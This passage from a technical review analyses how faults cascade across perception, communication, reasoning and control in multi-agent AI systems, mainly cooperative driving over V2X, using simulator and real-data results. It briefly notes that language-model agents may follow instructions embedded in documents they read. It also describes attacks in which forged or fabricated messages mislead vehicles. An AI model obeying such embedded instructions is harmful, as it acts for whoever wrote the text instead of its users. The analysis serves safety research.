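# Safety analysis across the layers of multi-agent AI systems: how faults in perception, communication, reasoning and control combine

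## What the layers are and why each cannot be checked alone

A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents that work on connected tasks and rely on one another's information. An agent is a vehicle, robot or program that takes in information, decides and acts with some independence. Examples of such systems include cars that warn each other of obstacles, robots that share a warehouse floor, and language models that divide up a software project. Safety analysis identifies how such a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. This is harder than for a single machine because a mistake inside one agent can cause another to act wrongly, even if the second agent has no fault of its own.

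Each agent turns inputs into actions through an ordered set of functions called the stack. The stack has four layers: perception, communication, reasoning (which includes prediction and planning) and control.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a parked van hides a pedestrian. Engineers call this car the ego vehicle because they describe the scene from its point of view. Its perception layer consists of cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), and the software that finds objects in their data. This layer detects the van and reports the crossing as empty, even though nothing in it is broken. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence in V2X-Enabled Transportation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats such blocked views as a physical limit on any vehicle that depends on its own sensors. Higher resolution does not help, and the pedestrian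 comes into sight too late for the car to respond gradually.

A second car, coming the other way, has a clear view and can send a warning by V2X, the radio link between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks. Some researchers want cars to send these warnings in ordinary language. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message that a pedestrian ten metres ahead is about to cross from the right but may hesitate. The ego vehicle's reasoning layer then has to work out where the pedestrian is (the sender's right is the ego vehicle's left), predict whether the pedestrian will step out, and plan to slow down. The control layer turns the plan into brake pressure.

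Dirt on the second car's camera is a fault, meaning a defect or disturbance. If it leads that car's software to place the pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the kerb, that wrong internal state is an error. The ego vehicle receives this position in the second car's message and keeps its speed instead of braking, and this wrong behaviour is a failure. Once the ego vehicle is too close and too fast to stop, it is in a hazard, a state that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Here, harm occurs only if the pedestrian steps out. The whole chain, from one car's perception to another car's control, is a cascade, in which one error causes others in further layers or agents.

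### The same layers in language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a large language model to reason. It takes its input from documents, web pages and the outputs of software tools instead of sensors, and it acts through tool calls that run code, send an email or change a database instead of through motion. A case equivalent to the hidden pedestrian arises when one agent is about to delete records that a customer still needs, and only another agent has read the document that shows this.

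The comparison is inexact in several ways. Engineers can state a lidar's error in centimetres, but no calibration covers the ways a document's author may be mistaken or dishonest. A document can also contain instructions, and a model may follow them as if its user had given them. The layers also overlap, because one model reads, interprets and plans in a single pass, and it receives other agents' messages as text, much like any other document. A moving car must act many times a second and cannot undo a collision, while many tool calls can wait for a person's approval and some can be reversed.

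Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, use eleven layers rather than four, from hardware and power at the bottom, through models and data, to the agents on top. They expect errors to spread between agents within a layer and between layers in both directions, but more often upward because the upper functions depend on the lower ones. They therefore conclude that nobody can secure reliability one layer at a time. The chapter sets out research problems and contains no experiments, so they support this conclusion only by reasoning about how the parts depend on each other.

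### How another agent's error enters a decision

Gao and colleagues write the dependence down for a group of driving agents. In slightly simplified notation, each agent *i* first passes its observations *O* over the last few time steps through a reasoning module *R*:

$$r_i = R_i(O_i)$$

The result *r* describes the scene, the objects in it, the agent's target and its intention. The agent packs this with its own state *s*, such as position, speed and heading, into a message *m*:

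$$m_i = (r_i, s_i)$$

An action module *D* then chooses the action *a* from the agent's own observations, its own message and the messages of all the others:

$$a_i = D_i\big(O_i,\; m_i,\; \{T_{ji}(m_j) : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Here *T* translates each incoming message into the receiver's frame of reference. The two modules, *R* and *D*, divide the system into broader parts than the four layers do. *R* covers perception and part of reasoning, and *D* covers the rest of reasoning and the choice of action, while *m* and *T* represent communication.

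Put the first two formulas into the third, and the other agent's whole inner life turns up inside the ego vehicle's decision:

$$a_i = D_i\big(O_i,\; m_i,\; \{T_{ji}(R_j(O_j), s_j) : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Agent *i*'s action *a* can therefore be wrong even if its own sensors and modules are flawless, because agent *j* observed badly, reasoned badly or misjudged its own position, or because the translation introduced an error. In a group of four, each decision uses three such messages. Good designs compare messages with agent *i*'s own observations, but the messages that matter most are often the hardest to check this way. For example, the warning about the pedestrian is valuable because the ego vehicle cannot see behind the van.

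The translation step deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. For numerical coordinates, it is a rotation and a shift that depend on each vehicle's pose (its position and orientation). If the sender's heading is off by five degrees, a pedestrian 40 metres away from it appears about 3.5 metres to one side of their true position, roughly the width of a lane. A phrase such as "from the left" needs more conversions, each of which can introduce an error. Gao and colleagues use a language model to turn the phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a degree of confidence, rotate those values, and then use a language model to rewrite the sentence from the receiver's viewpoint.

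The formula leaves a feedback loop implicit. When the ego vehicle brakes, the cars behind it see its brake lights, so its action becomes part of their next observations. Zhang and colleagues include this loop in their formalism, where each round's output updates the sensing, perception and decisions of the next. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, *R* takes only an agent's own observations as input, so agents do not pass on each other's statements directly, and a false statement spreads through the cars' actions. Language-model agents often build on each other's text, so a false statement can spread among them through words alone.

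### What agents share

In cooperative perception, several agents combine their sensor information into one picture of the surroundings. Designers can have them combine it at any of three points, and the choice determines which errors the agents pass to each other.

In early fusion, the cars share raw sensor data. If the second car's software overlooks the pedestrian, the ego vehicle can still find the pedestrian in the second car's laser points. But raw data takes more bandwidth, and the cars must align fast streams of it in time. In late fusion, the cars share finished detections, such as a box around each object. These messages are small, and cars with different equipment can use them more easily, but the receiver cannot recover a pedestrian whom the sender missed. Intermediate fusion, now in wide use, shares the compressed internal features of a neural network. These features keep more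 detail than a box and take less bandwidth than raw data. However, two cars with different sensors, networks or software versions may produce features that do not match, and a routine update to just one car can cause such a mismatch.

Agents can also send messages in natural language. These messages are short and can express intentions and doubts ("may hesitate") that a bounding box cannot, but they are ambiguous in ways that coordinates are not.

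### Accident and intent on one channel

Aviation has long separated safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm, with different definitions and largely separate institutions. *Safety Versus Security in Aviation* (Wipf, 2020) shows how a radio channel can make the two hard to separate. Rescue helicopters flying in poor visibility may rely solely on satellite signals to find their position, and those signals arrive over an open frequency. The pilot loses the position whether the cause is noise, which is a safety matter, or deliberate interference, which is a security matter.

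Leveson's *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) generalises the point. Accidents and attacks differ in intent but lead to the same losses, so an adversary only adds causes to the analyst's existing list. Many protections also work against both. A mechanical limiter keeps a centrifuge from spinning too fast whether the command came from a confused operator or an intruder. A car that slows whenever its view is blocked is safer whether a warning was lost or deliberately suppressed.

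There is a strong case for analyzing accidental faults and attacks together wherever agents share a channel, because a receiver that gets no message usually cannot tell why. But an attacker can choose the worst moment to interfere and can forge several reports that agree with each other, which random noise does not do. An estimate of how often messages are lost by chance is therefore a poor guide to how often they will be lost under attack.

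### Parts that work and a system that fails

The traditional way to analyze a complex machine is to examine each component separately, estimate how likely it is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis, explain that this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the interactions must be simple enough to examine two at a time. Older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough for the method to work.

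Cooperating agents break all of these conditions. They are not independent, because in the formula above each agent's action depends on everyone's messages. A detector that does well on a fixed set of images will receive different images once its output steers the car. Braking and brake lights create feedback. Faults can also combine in pairs, so an ego vehicle may handle any single false report correctly but fail when two false reports agree. A test with only one sender would not reveal this failure.

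The central claim of system safety theory is therefore that a loss can occur even when every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to signal the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The sensors, software and engines all met their specifications, yet the software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

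The software would have passed any check against its own requirements, because the missing fact concerned how the legs and the software would interact. Whether the defective requirements mean that a component failed is partly a dispute about words. Leveson adds that, conversely, a system can be safe with unreliable components if its design tolerates their failures. Component tests are still necessary, since cooperation cannot make a car with bad brakes safe, but they only check whether each component meets its own requirements.

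Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the theory to systems that contain AI. They argue that each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. However, they work through a simple control system and list systems with several AI agents among the cases they have not yet fully addressed. Xing and Lin make the same claim about groups of agents, which can compete destructively for a shared resource even when each agent behaves as intended.

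*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that interactions remain, but are harder to see, when one large model does everything to avoid faults at interfaces. Such a model combines many components, inputs and human choices into what looks like a single part.

### Testing the whole, and putting a number on it

To find faults that arise from interactions, a test has to let those interactions happen. In an open-loop test, engineers feed a system recorded data and compare its outputs with the right answers, but the outputs don't affect later inputs. If a planner brakes slightly late, its next image still comes from a drive in which the driver braked on time, so its mistakes never add up. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions affect its next input, so braking late leaves the car closer to the crossing in the next image.

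Researchers mostly run closed-loop driving tests in simulators. Gao and colleagues use CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with four connected cars in each of 32 critical scenarios. Their closed-loop test still leaves out the distance a car travels while waiting for a model's answer, because the simulator moves forward only after every model has delivered its output. A real car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel nearly 14 metres during a one-second delay.

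The usual yardstick is the driving score. It multiplies *R*, the percentage of the route that a car completes, by a penalty factor *P* that starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of a public ranking of driving systems, define the factor as a product:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here *n* is the number of violations of type *j*, and *p* is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. Participants discovered that this rewards giving up. Since every violation multiplies the whole score down, a car that expects more of them does better to stop early. CARLA therefore changed the penalty in March 2025, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new form:

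$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

with *c* at 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a fixed object. The effect is easy to see for a car that hits one other vehicle in every quarter of its route:

| Share of route completed | Collisions | Score, older rule | Score, newer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

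This car would score higher by stopping halfway under the older rule, but by driving on under the newer one, despite its collisions. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions, which matters when reading research because some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, still use the older kind of penalty.

Neither version measures safety alone. Under both rules, a car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and hits nobody. The collision counts are therefore worth reading alongside the score. Gao and colleagues report them per kilometre, separately for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects.

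## Errors in perception that agents share

Cars that combine their views can detect far more than any of them does alone. In *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), coverage of the joint field of view was about 0.23 for a single vehicle and 0.64 for one that added the views of two neighbours. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated a motorway on which half the vehicles shared what they detected. A car on its own could locate about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres to an accuracy of five metres, because other traffic blocked its view of the rest. With sharing and error-free data, it could locate about 98%.

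With noise added to every car's sensors, the figure with sharing dropped to about 75%. A lone car with the same noisy sensors reached 50%, so sharing still helped, but the result was barely better than that of a lone car with good sensors.

### How combining views creates new errors

An ego vehicle that receives finished detections has to convert each report to its own coordinates and update it to the present moment, decide which reports concern the same object, and merge those into one position. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation of the same kind of motorway, found that the matching can fail even with accurate data. Its program never groups two reports from one sender, since a sender should list each object once. If a sender reports two positions close together and the program has already matched one of them to the ego vehicle's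 own sighting, the other report has no group to join and stays on the map as a car that does not exist.

These ghosts were most common at short range, where a car has the least time to recognise that it is braking unnecessarily. When the typical error in the senders' satellite positioning grew from 0.5 to 2 metres, the ego vehicle produced many more ghosts but found only about 2% fewer real vehicles. A developer who tracked only the share of real vehicles found would hardly notice that perception had worsened.

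Agents can also agree on a wrong result. According to *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), agents with identical perception models and similar viewpoints can all miss the same object. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail for the same reason and so do not back each other up. The paper also notes that researchers rarely document the conditions under which collaboration makes things worse.

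### Six error patterns

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, went looking for those conditions. They compared what the ego vehicle detects alone with what it detects using its partners' data, on identical scenes. Their standard is strict. Cooperation commits an error when it spoils a correct detection, and also when it fails to repair a wrong one. Each can involve a missed, a misplaced or an invented object:

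| | Ego vehicle alone was right ("misleading" error) | Ego vehicle alone was wrong ("miscorrected" error) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Cooperation loses an object that the car had found | The object stays missing |
| Misplaced object | Cooperation shifts a well-placed box | The box is still in the wrong place |
| Invented object | Cooperation adds an object in empty space | The car's own phantom object survives |

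To separate missed from misplaced objects, they use intersection over union (IoU). This is the area where the detected box and the true box overlap, seen from above, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(b_{\text{detected}} \cap b_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(b_{\text{detected}} \cup b_{\text{true}})}$$

An IoU of zero counts as a missed object, a value above zero and up to 0.5 as a misplaced one, and a value above 0.5 as a correct detection. A sideways shift of only 67 centimetres brings the IoU down to 0.5 for a car two metres wide, as does a shift of only 20 centimetres for a pedestrian's box 60 centimetres wide.

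The "miscorrected" column covers more cases than its name suggests. If the ego vehicle cannot see a car and a partner reports it one metre to the side of its true position, the column counts this as a misplaced object that cooperation failed to repair, even though the ego vehicle is better informed than it was. The column also counts objects that none of the agents can see, so these totals partly measure how difficult a scene is.

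### Accuracy on recorded scenes

Guo and colleagues first ran six systems on simulator recordings from OPV2V, a dataset of more than 70 scenarios with 11,464 frames and 232,913 labelled vehicles. One system used early fusion, one used late fusion, and four (F-Cooper, DiscoNet, AttFusion and V2X-ViT) used intermediate fusion. They scored the systems by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. AP is the share of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over settings that range from finding few of the real objects to finding nearly all of them.

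The systems scored 0.87 to 0.96 with lidar on every agent, 0.68 to 0.89 with a mixture of lidar and camera agents, and 0.49 to 0.73 with cameras on every agent. Early fusion ran only with lidar because there was no method for pooling raw images directly. Averaged over the five systems that ran all three ways, lidar scored 22% higher than the mixture and 65% higher than cameras. Guo and colleagues give 87% for the comparison with cameras, which does not follow from their table.

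In all 16 combinations of system and sensor, failures to repair outnumbered spoiled detections. V2X-ViT had 0.2 spoiling errors and 0.9 failures to repair per frame with lidar, and 1.3 and 6.0 with cameras. Spoiling was rare for good systems, but late fusion with cameras shifted two objects per frame that the ego vehicle had placed correctly by itself.

Guo and colleagues also compared vehicles and roadside units as partners, using a second simulated dataset, V2XSet, and one randomly chosen partner per scene. Another vehicle helped more than a roadside unit under intermediate and late fusion, but the roadside unit helped more under early fusion. They suspect that a roadside unit's view from above is hard to merge with a car's features, while its raw data may be sharper. Both kinds of partner gave better results than driving alone, and errors increased with distance.

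### When the car drives on what it is told

The closed-loop tests connected four of the systems to driving software in V2Xverse, a platform built on CARLA. Of 32 standard routes, the tests used only those that the software completed without a violation when it had perfect perception, so that later failures would point to perception. A new roadside unit appeared 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds, so the car always had a partner. In some runs the partner's messages arrived 500 to 1,000 milliseconds late. In others the partner's pose was wrong by up to 0.6 metres along each axis and up to 0.6 degrees.

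The table gives driving scores, with the share of routes that had a collision in brackets:

| Perception | Normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 (26.3%) | 72.9 (31.6%) | 64.2 (42.1%) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (26.3%) | 71.2 (36.8%) | 74.3 (31.6%) |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 (31.6%) | 71.2 (31.6%) | 62.5 (42.1%) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (26.3%) | 65.1 (42.1%) | 77.2 (26.3%) |
| Vehicle alone | 69.1 (36.8%) | unaffected | unaffected |

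With good communication, every cooperative system scored higher than the vehicle driving alone, and V2X-ViT scored highest. Under delay, V2X-ViT fell from 81.0 to 65.1, the lowest of the four systems and below the lone vehicle's 69.1, while the other three stayed above 69.1. Under pose errors, V2X-ViT held up well, but early fusion and F-Cooper dropped below the lone vehicle. Only late fusion outperformed the lone vehicle under both delay and pose errors.

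With delay, V2X-ViT still covered slightly more of its routes than the lone vehicle (76.0% against 74.7%), but it lost points for violations along the way.

Guo and colleagues describe two of the collisions. In one, a vehicle approaches from far off and crosses an intersection. The ego vehicle detects it and slows down when messages arrive on time, but when they arrive late, the other vehicle is missing from the combined picture and the ego vehicle drives into it. In the other, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The ego vehicle sees the pedestrian early and stops when the poses are correct, but with a pose error it misjudges where the pedestrian is and brakes too late. Guo and colleagues class this collision as a spoiled position. If that label is right, the ego vehicle's own detector had located the pedestrian correctly at that moment, and the vehicle would have done better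 to ignore its partner's data.

One study counted each kind of error in the last ten seconds of every drive, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each additional error changed the odds of a violation, meaning a collision, leaving the road or failing to finish. The odds are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none. In normal conditions, only one kind of error had a statistically significant link to violations: each misplaced object left unrepaired went with 1.9% higher odds. Under delay, the odds were 13.7% higher for each spoiled position, 3.7% higher for each phantom left in place and 1.5% higher for each object left missing. Under pose errors, spoiled positions were the strongest predictor, with each one going with 16.9% higher odds.

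### How far the driving results can be trusted

Guo and colleagues do not state how many routes passed their filter, but it was almost certainly 19. Every collision rate is 26.3, 31.6, 36.8 or 42.1%, which correspond to 5, 6, 7 and 8 routes out of 19. No other number of routes up to 32 gives 26.3%.

With only 19 routes, a single route matters a great deal. The lone vehicle crashed on seven routes, and V2X-ViT under delay crashed on eight. The driving scores are no more reliable, because one route can move the average by up to 5.3 points and the gap between 65.1 and 69.1 is only four. Even the rise in V2X-ViT's own collisions, from five routes to eight, could be luck. Suppose exactly three routes changed, all for the worse. If each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four.

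All eight disturbed runs scored lower than the same system's undisturbed run. We can fairly safely conclude that late messages and wrong poses harm cooperative driving in this simulator, and that the harm can be about as large as the benefit of cooperating. The evidence is weaker for the claim that V2X-ViT in particular does worse under delay than driving without cooperation, which needs testing on many more routes.

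The regression also needs care because it shows only association, and a crowded junction can cause both more perception errors and more crashes. Testing six kinds of error at the 5% level would produce at least one spurious link about a quarter of the time, so the result for normal conditions (p = 0.047) is weak. Some counts are close to 100 in ten seconds, which suggests that one unseen car is counted again in every frame. The link between spoiled positions and violations is more believable because it appears under both disturbances at a similar size.

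Better perception may also fail to improve driving. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) ran 85 routes on the same platform with a different planner. The planner alone scored 57.6, and CoDriving, an existing cooperative system that feeds shared information into its planner, scored only 59.1. CoSel leaves its planner unchanged and uses detections, including shared ones, only to reject unsafe trajectories that the planner proposes. It scored 62.9 with the ego vehicle's own detections and 70.7 when the roadside unit's were added. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. In the V2Xverse examples, the ego vehicle could itself see 97.7% of the things that made the expert driver brake, so a planner that learns by imitation gets almost no practice in acting on a partner's warning.

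### Misalignment on real roads

Simulators usually give roadside units exact positions, which are harder to obtain in practice. Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, used V2X-Seq, which contains recordings of real traffic from a vehicle and a roadside lidar. The receiver could use only messages already captured and positions estimated at the time, as it would on the road. At a strict IoU of 0.7, the vehicle alone had an average precision of 62.2 out of 100. Late fusion raised this to 63.2, and three intermediate-fusion networks scored between 61.1 and 63.0, one of them below the vehicle alone. With position corrections that the dataset's makers had worked out afterwards, late fusion reached 69.5, so position errors had removed most of the benefit of cooperating.

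At a looser IoU threshold of 0.5, the best of the three networks improved on the lone vehicle by nearly seven points. So the partner did reveal hidden vehicles, but the networks put the boxes in the wrong place, which repeats the misplaced-object pattern in real data.

The error shifts every object in a message by the same amount in the same direction, and it changes slowly over time. A receiver can therefore measure the shift on vehicles that both agents detect and use it to correct the positions of those that only the partner detects. However, 38% of messages contain no vehicle that both detect. CoMET reuses its last estimate of the shift for those messages, and it recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

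The 69.5 is probably too high. The dataset's makers used the same corrections to build the "true" positions of objects that only the roadside unit sees, so boxes placed with these corrections match those positions partly by construction. The corrections are also exactly zero on 28% of the test messages, where nobody could estimate a value.

The pose errors in Guo and colleagues' simulation look mild compared with the disagreements in these recordings. In about a fifth of the real frames with at least three vehicles labelled from both viewpoints, the two sets of labels differed by more than 1.5 metres. Tracking and prediction can enlarge such an offset.

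Cooperation still helps. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, measured a gain of 7 to 15 points on two real-world datasets, under those datasets' own more favourable assumptions. They also show why robustness in simulation can mislead. In their simulation, corrupting one partner's data with random noise lowered the score by only 0.7 points, because several other agents saw the same objects and outvoted it. But on one large real corridor, only about 6% of vehicles were connected. In one part of a real-world dataset, 27% of frames had no partner, though in another part almost every frame had at least one. A car with a single partner has no other agents to outvote a bad report, whether the cause is a misaligned sensor or deliberate deception.

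### Old pictures of moving cars

In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) recorded data from three cars and a roadside unit, including the measured speed of the radio link between them. They used this speed to calculate how long different systems' messages would take to send. CoSDH, which sends the least data, would need 298 milliseconds with one partner and 893 with three, so the delays of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds used by Guo and colleagues are realistic for systems that share features. V2VNet, an older system with very large messages, would need 107 seconds.

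That delay is far too long for driving, but the results show on real data that cooperating vehicles can do worse than a single vehicle. At an IoU of 0.3, V2VNet with three partners scored 0.81 on a hypothetical unlimited network but 0.32 over the measured link, while single cars with standard detectors scored 0.34 to 0.38. Adding partners lowered V2VNet's score because their messages competed for the same channel. CoSDH, which sends smaller messages, reached 0.75 over the same link, so message size matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues gave all their systems the same delay, which favors the systems that send the most data.

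Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, replayed part of this dataset with CoSDH's messages 893 milliseconds old. Average precision at an IoU of 0.7, with height now included in the overlap, fell from 23.8 to 17.0. In one scene, a vehicle had moved 5.6 metres during the delay. The combined picture missed the vehicle at its current position and showed a ghost at its old one, so one late message caused two of the six errors. On a separate set of scenes, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced accuracy by about half as much as the full delay did.

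Sun and colleagues found delay much less harmful. With corrected positions, a delay of 400 milliseconds lowered performance by only 2.3 points. This is probably because their receiver first moves each reported vehicle forward along its estimated path, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the loss from using old features without adjustment. Yang and colleagues also assumed perfectly known poses, so any misalignment in a real car would add to the loss they measured.

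Accuracy figures labelled "no delay" may already include some delay. Wu and colleagues note that three widely used real-world datasets have timing errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds between agents. One of them is V2V4Real, whose cars had no hardware synchronisation of their sensors, according to *CATS-V2V* (2025). At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds.

Some staleness comes from the messaging rules. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the European standard for these messages, which limits repetition to keep the radio channel free. A sender need not report a known vehicle again until it has moved four metres, noticeably changed its speed or heading, or gone unreported for a second. For a known pedestrian the interval is half a second, in which someone walking normally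 covers about 70 centimetres. The receiver can extrapolate from the last reported speed, but the estimate will be wrong if the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb.

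## Messages that are lost, late or false

The ego vehicle can estimate a pedestrian's current position from an old report only if it knows how old the report is, which it usually learns from the sender's timestamp. A receiver has little evidence, apart from the message itself, that the timestamp and much of the other content are correct.

### What a receiver takes on trust

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, a framework for testing driving-assistance functions that depend on radio messages, write the problem of time as a formula. If the receiver reads a message at time *t* and the message carries the timestamp *t̂*, the receiver computes its age as

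$$\Delta = t - \hat{t}$$

A message's true age depends on when the sender made it. If the sender's clock is half a second ahead, a report that is half a second old looks new.

The receiver also relies on the sender's position, and satellite positioning can drop out in a tunnel. It relies on the sender's identity, including that three apparent senders are three separate vehicles. It also relies on the content of the message, such as whether there is a pedestrian, and on the sender's abilities, since a report of an empty crossing is weak evidence if the sending car cannot see the kerb.

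One remedy for the last problem is to have senders describe their own limits. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, tested drones that broadcast their position, their intended path, how well they can currently observe their surroundings, and how reliable their satellite positioning is, ten times a second. This helps with limits that the drone can detect, but a drone with an undetected sensor misalignment will still report that its sensors are working normally.

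A lack of messages also needs interpreting, because it can mean either that the road is empty or that a nearby car has no radio. In one of the LAST-V2X simulations, two cars approached the same crossing. When both had radios, the later one gave way in all ten runs and they stayed 12.7 metres apart. When only one had a radio, they came within 5.6 metres of each other and touched in two of ten runs, the same outcome as when neither had one.

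### What a signature proves

Connected cars sign their messages. An authority issues each car a certificate and a matching secret key, and a receiver can verify that a message came from a holder of that key and that nobody changed it in transit. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an automotive and telecommunications industry association, gives three ways in which a message can pass this check and still be false. Someone may be using a stolen key, an intruder may have altered the sender's software so that it signs false data, or the sender may be an untampered car with a broken sensor. The second car from the hidden-pedestrian example, with dirt on its camera, would put a valid signature on a wrong position.

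Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, call incorrect data from an authenticated sender "authenticated-but-wrong". The European standards body ETSI, in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), defines a misbehaving station as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether it is faulty or malicious.

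Signatures are still well worth having. In one of Sabet's simulations, drones that checked each message's signature, order and age rejected 166,744 invalid messages and accepted none. With authentication switched off, they accepted 163,874. Sabet points out that accepting a forged message is worse than losing a real one, because a loss only removes information, while a forgery can create a false agreement about who gives way.

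But such checks are designed to catch messages of this kind. Sabet also corrupted the satellite positions, so that genuine drones misestimated their own locations. The communicating drones then made on average about 8,500 fewer false judgements that the way was clear, and about 9,700 fewer that a conflict lay ahead, than drones that had no radio exchange. They did this by discounting doubtful data and flying more cautiously, which reduced traffic flow. Their performance still degraded badly at high densities.

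In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied cars that share raw sensor data or neural-network features. In more than 86% of simulated attempts, a single accepted participant made other cars detect objects that did not exist or miss ones that did. Network protection did not help because the sender falsified the data before putting it in a protected message.

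### When loss and delay do harm

A receiver with a trustworthy timestamp can at least refuse old messages. The functions in LAST-V2X have an age limit of 0.3 seconds for warnings about a car ahead, 0.5 seconds for reports of crossing or oncoming cars, and 1.0 second for traffic-light timing. Suppose a sender transmits every *T* seconds, each message takes *L* seconds to arrive, and the limit is *B*. The number of consecutive messages that must go missing before the information is certain to become too old is

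$$k^{*} = \left\lceil \frac{B - L}{T} \right\rceil$$

At ten messages a second and a delay of 20 milliseconds, the half-second limit corresponds to five messages and the 0.3-second limit to three. Scattered losses therefore do little damage, and a longer gap triggers a fallback.

Wu and colleagues ran each LAST-V2X scenario with two identical cars, one acting on the received messages and the other on the truth. They counted a communication failure only if the first car violated a safety rule and the second did not. At first, only 7 of 50 faulty scenarios met this criterion. The functions detected or tolerated most missing and late messages. Wrong messages that looked current changed the car's behavior more often.

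But the count rose from 7 to 32 when the researchers searched for worse timing and tighter encounters, so much of the initial tolerance came from lucky timing. They ran most of that search in a simplified simulator and had made some of the 50 faults deliberately weak, so neither number is an estimate of how often faults cause failures on real roads. The functions also follow simple fixed rules. Perception systems that merge shared data tolerate faults less well, as the drop in driving scores in Guo and colleagues' delay tests showed.

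A warning that never arrives can lead to a collision even when nothing is broken. In another LAST-V2X simulation, a lead car brakes hard while out of radio range of the third car and hidden from it by the second. When the second car passes the warning on, the third brakes 1.49 seconds after the lead car, and there are no collisions in ten runs. When the second car does not, the third brakes only once it can see the problem, after 3.52 seconds, and hits the car in front in seven of ten runs.

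More messages are also lost where traffic is dense, because every sender uses the same channel. In Sabet's simulations, 82 to 85% of messages reached their neighbours at 50 drones per square kilometre, but only about 31% did at 250. In the worst simulated radio conditions, about 76% of messages missed their deadline of 250 milliseconds even at the lower density, so a working link can carry mostly messages that are too old to act on. Because messages can be lost or late, a promise to give way between Sabet's drones expires after a short time, so a drone that misses the cancellation does not keep relying on the promise.

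### Four cars that talk

Age limits and signatures work on messages with fixed fields. *SafeCoop* (Gao et al., 2025) remains the most direct test of what happens when cars describe the scene to each other in ordinary language. In its 32 CARLA scenarios, the language model GPT-4.1-mini drives each of the four cars, and their radios reach 200 metres.

Gao and colleagues disturb these messages in four ways. They drop some or all of a message, or deliver an old message in place of the current one or alongside it. They also alter the content, such as the description of the weather or the sender's speed. In the fourth, they forge messages from vehicles that do not exist and combine this with altered content, so that several sources seem to confirm the same falsehood.

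| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km | Fixed objects hit per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, undisturbed | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Altered content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
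| Altered content, forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Cars that received messages with altered content had the lowest driving score, below that of cars that did not cooperate. Their score was low mainly because they completed only 43% of their routes. They hit fewer pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects per kilometre than the cars that did not cooperate.

Lost messages showed the opposite pattern. The score stayed about five points above that of driving alone, and was higher than when messages were altered, but the cars hit more vehicles than when driving alone (1.49 per kilometre against 1.04) and more pedestrians (0.88 against 0.65), the worst pedestrian result in the table. Gao and colleagues do not explain this. The score also penalises timeouts and slow driving, and the cars without cooperation took the longest, which may have lowered their score. The extra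 collisions may have occurred because a model that relies on warnings can treat missing ones as a sign that the road is clear, though nobody has tested this.

### How much of this is noise

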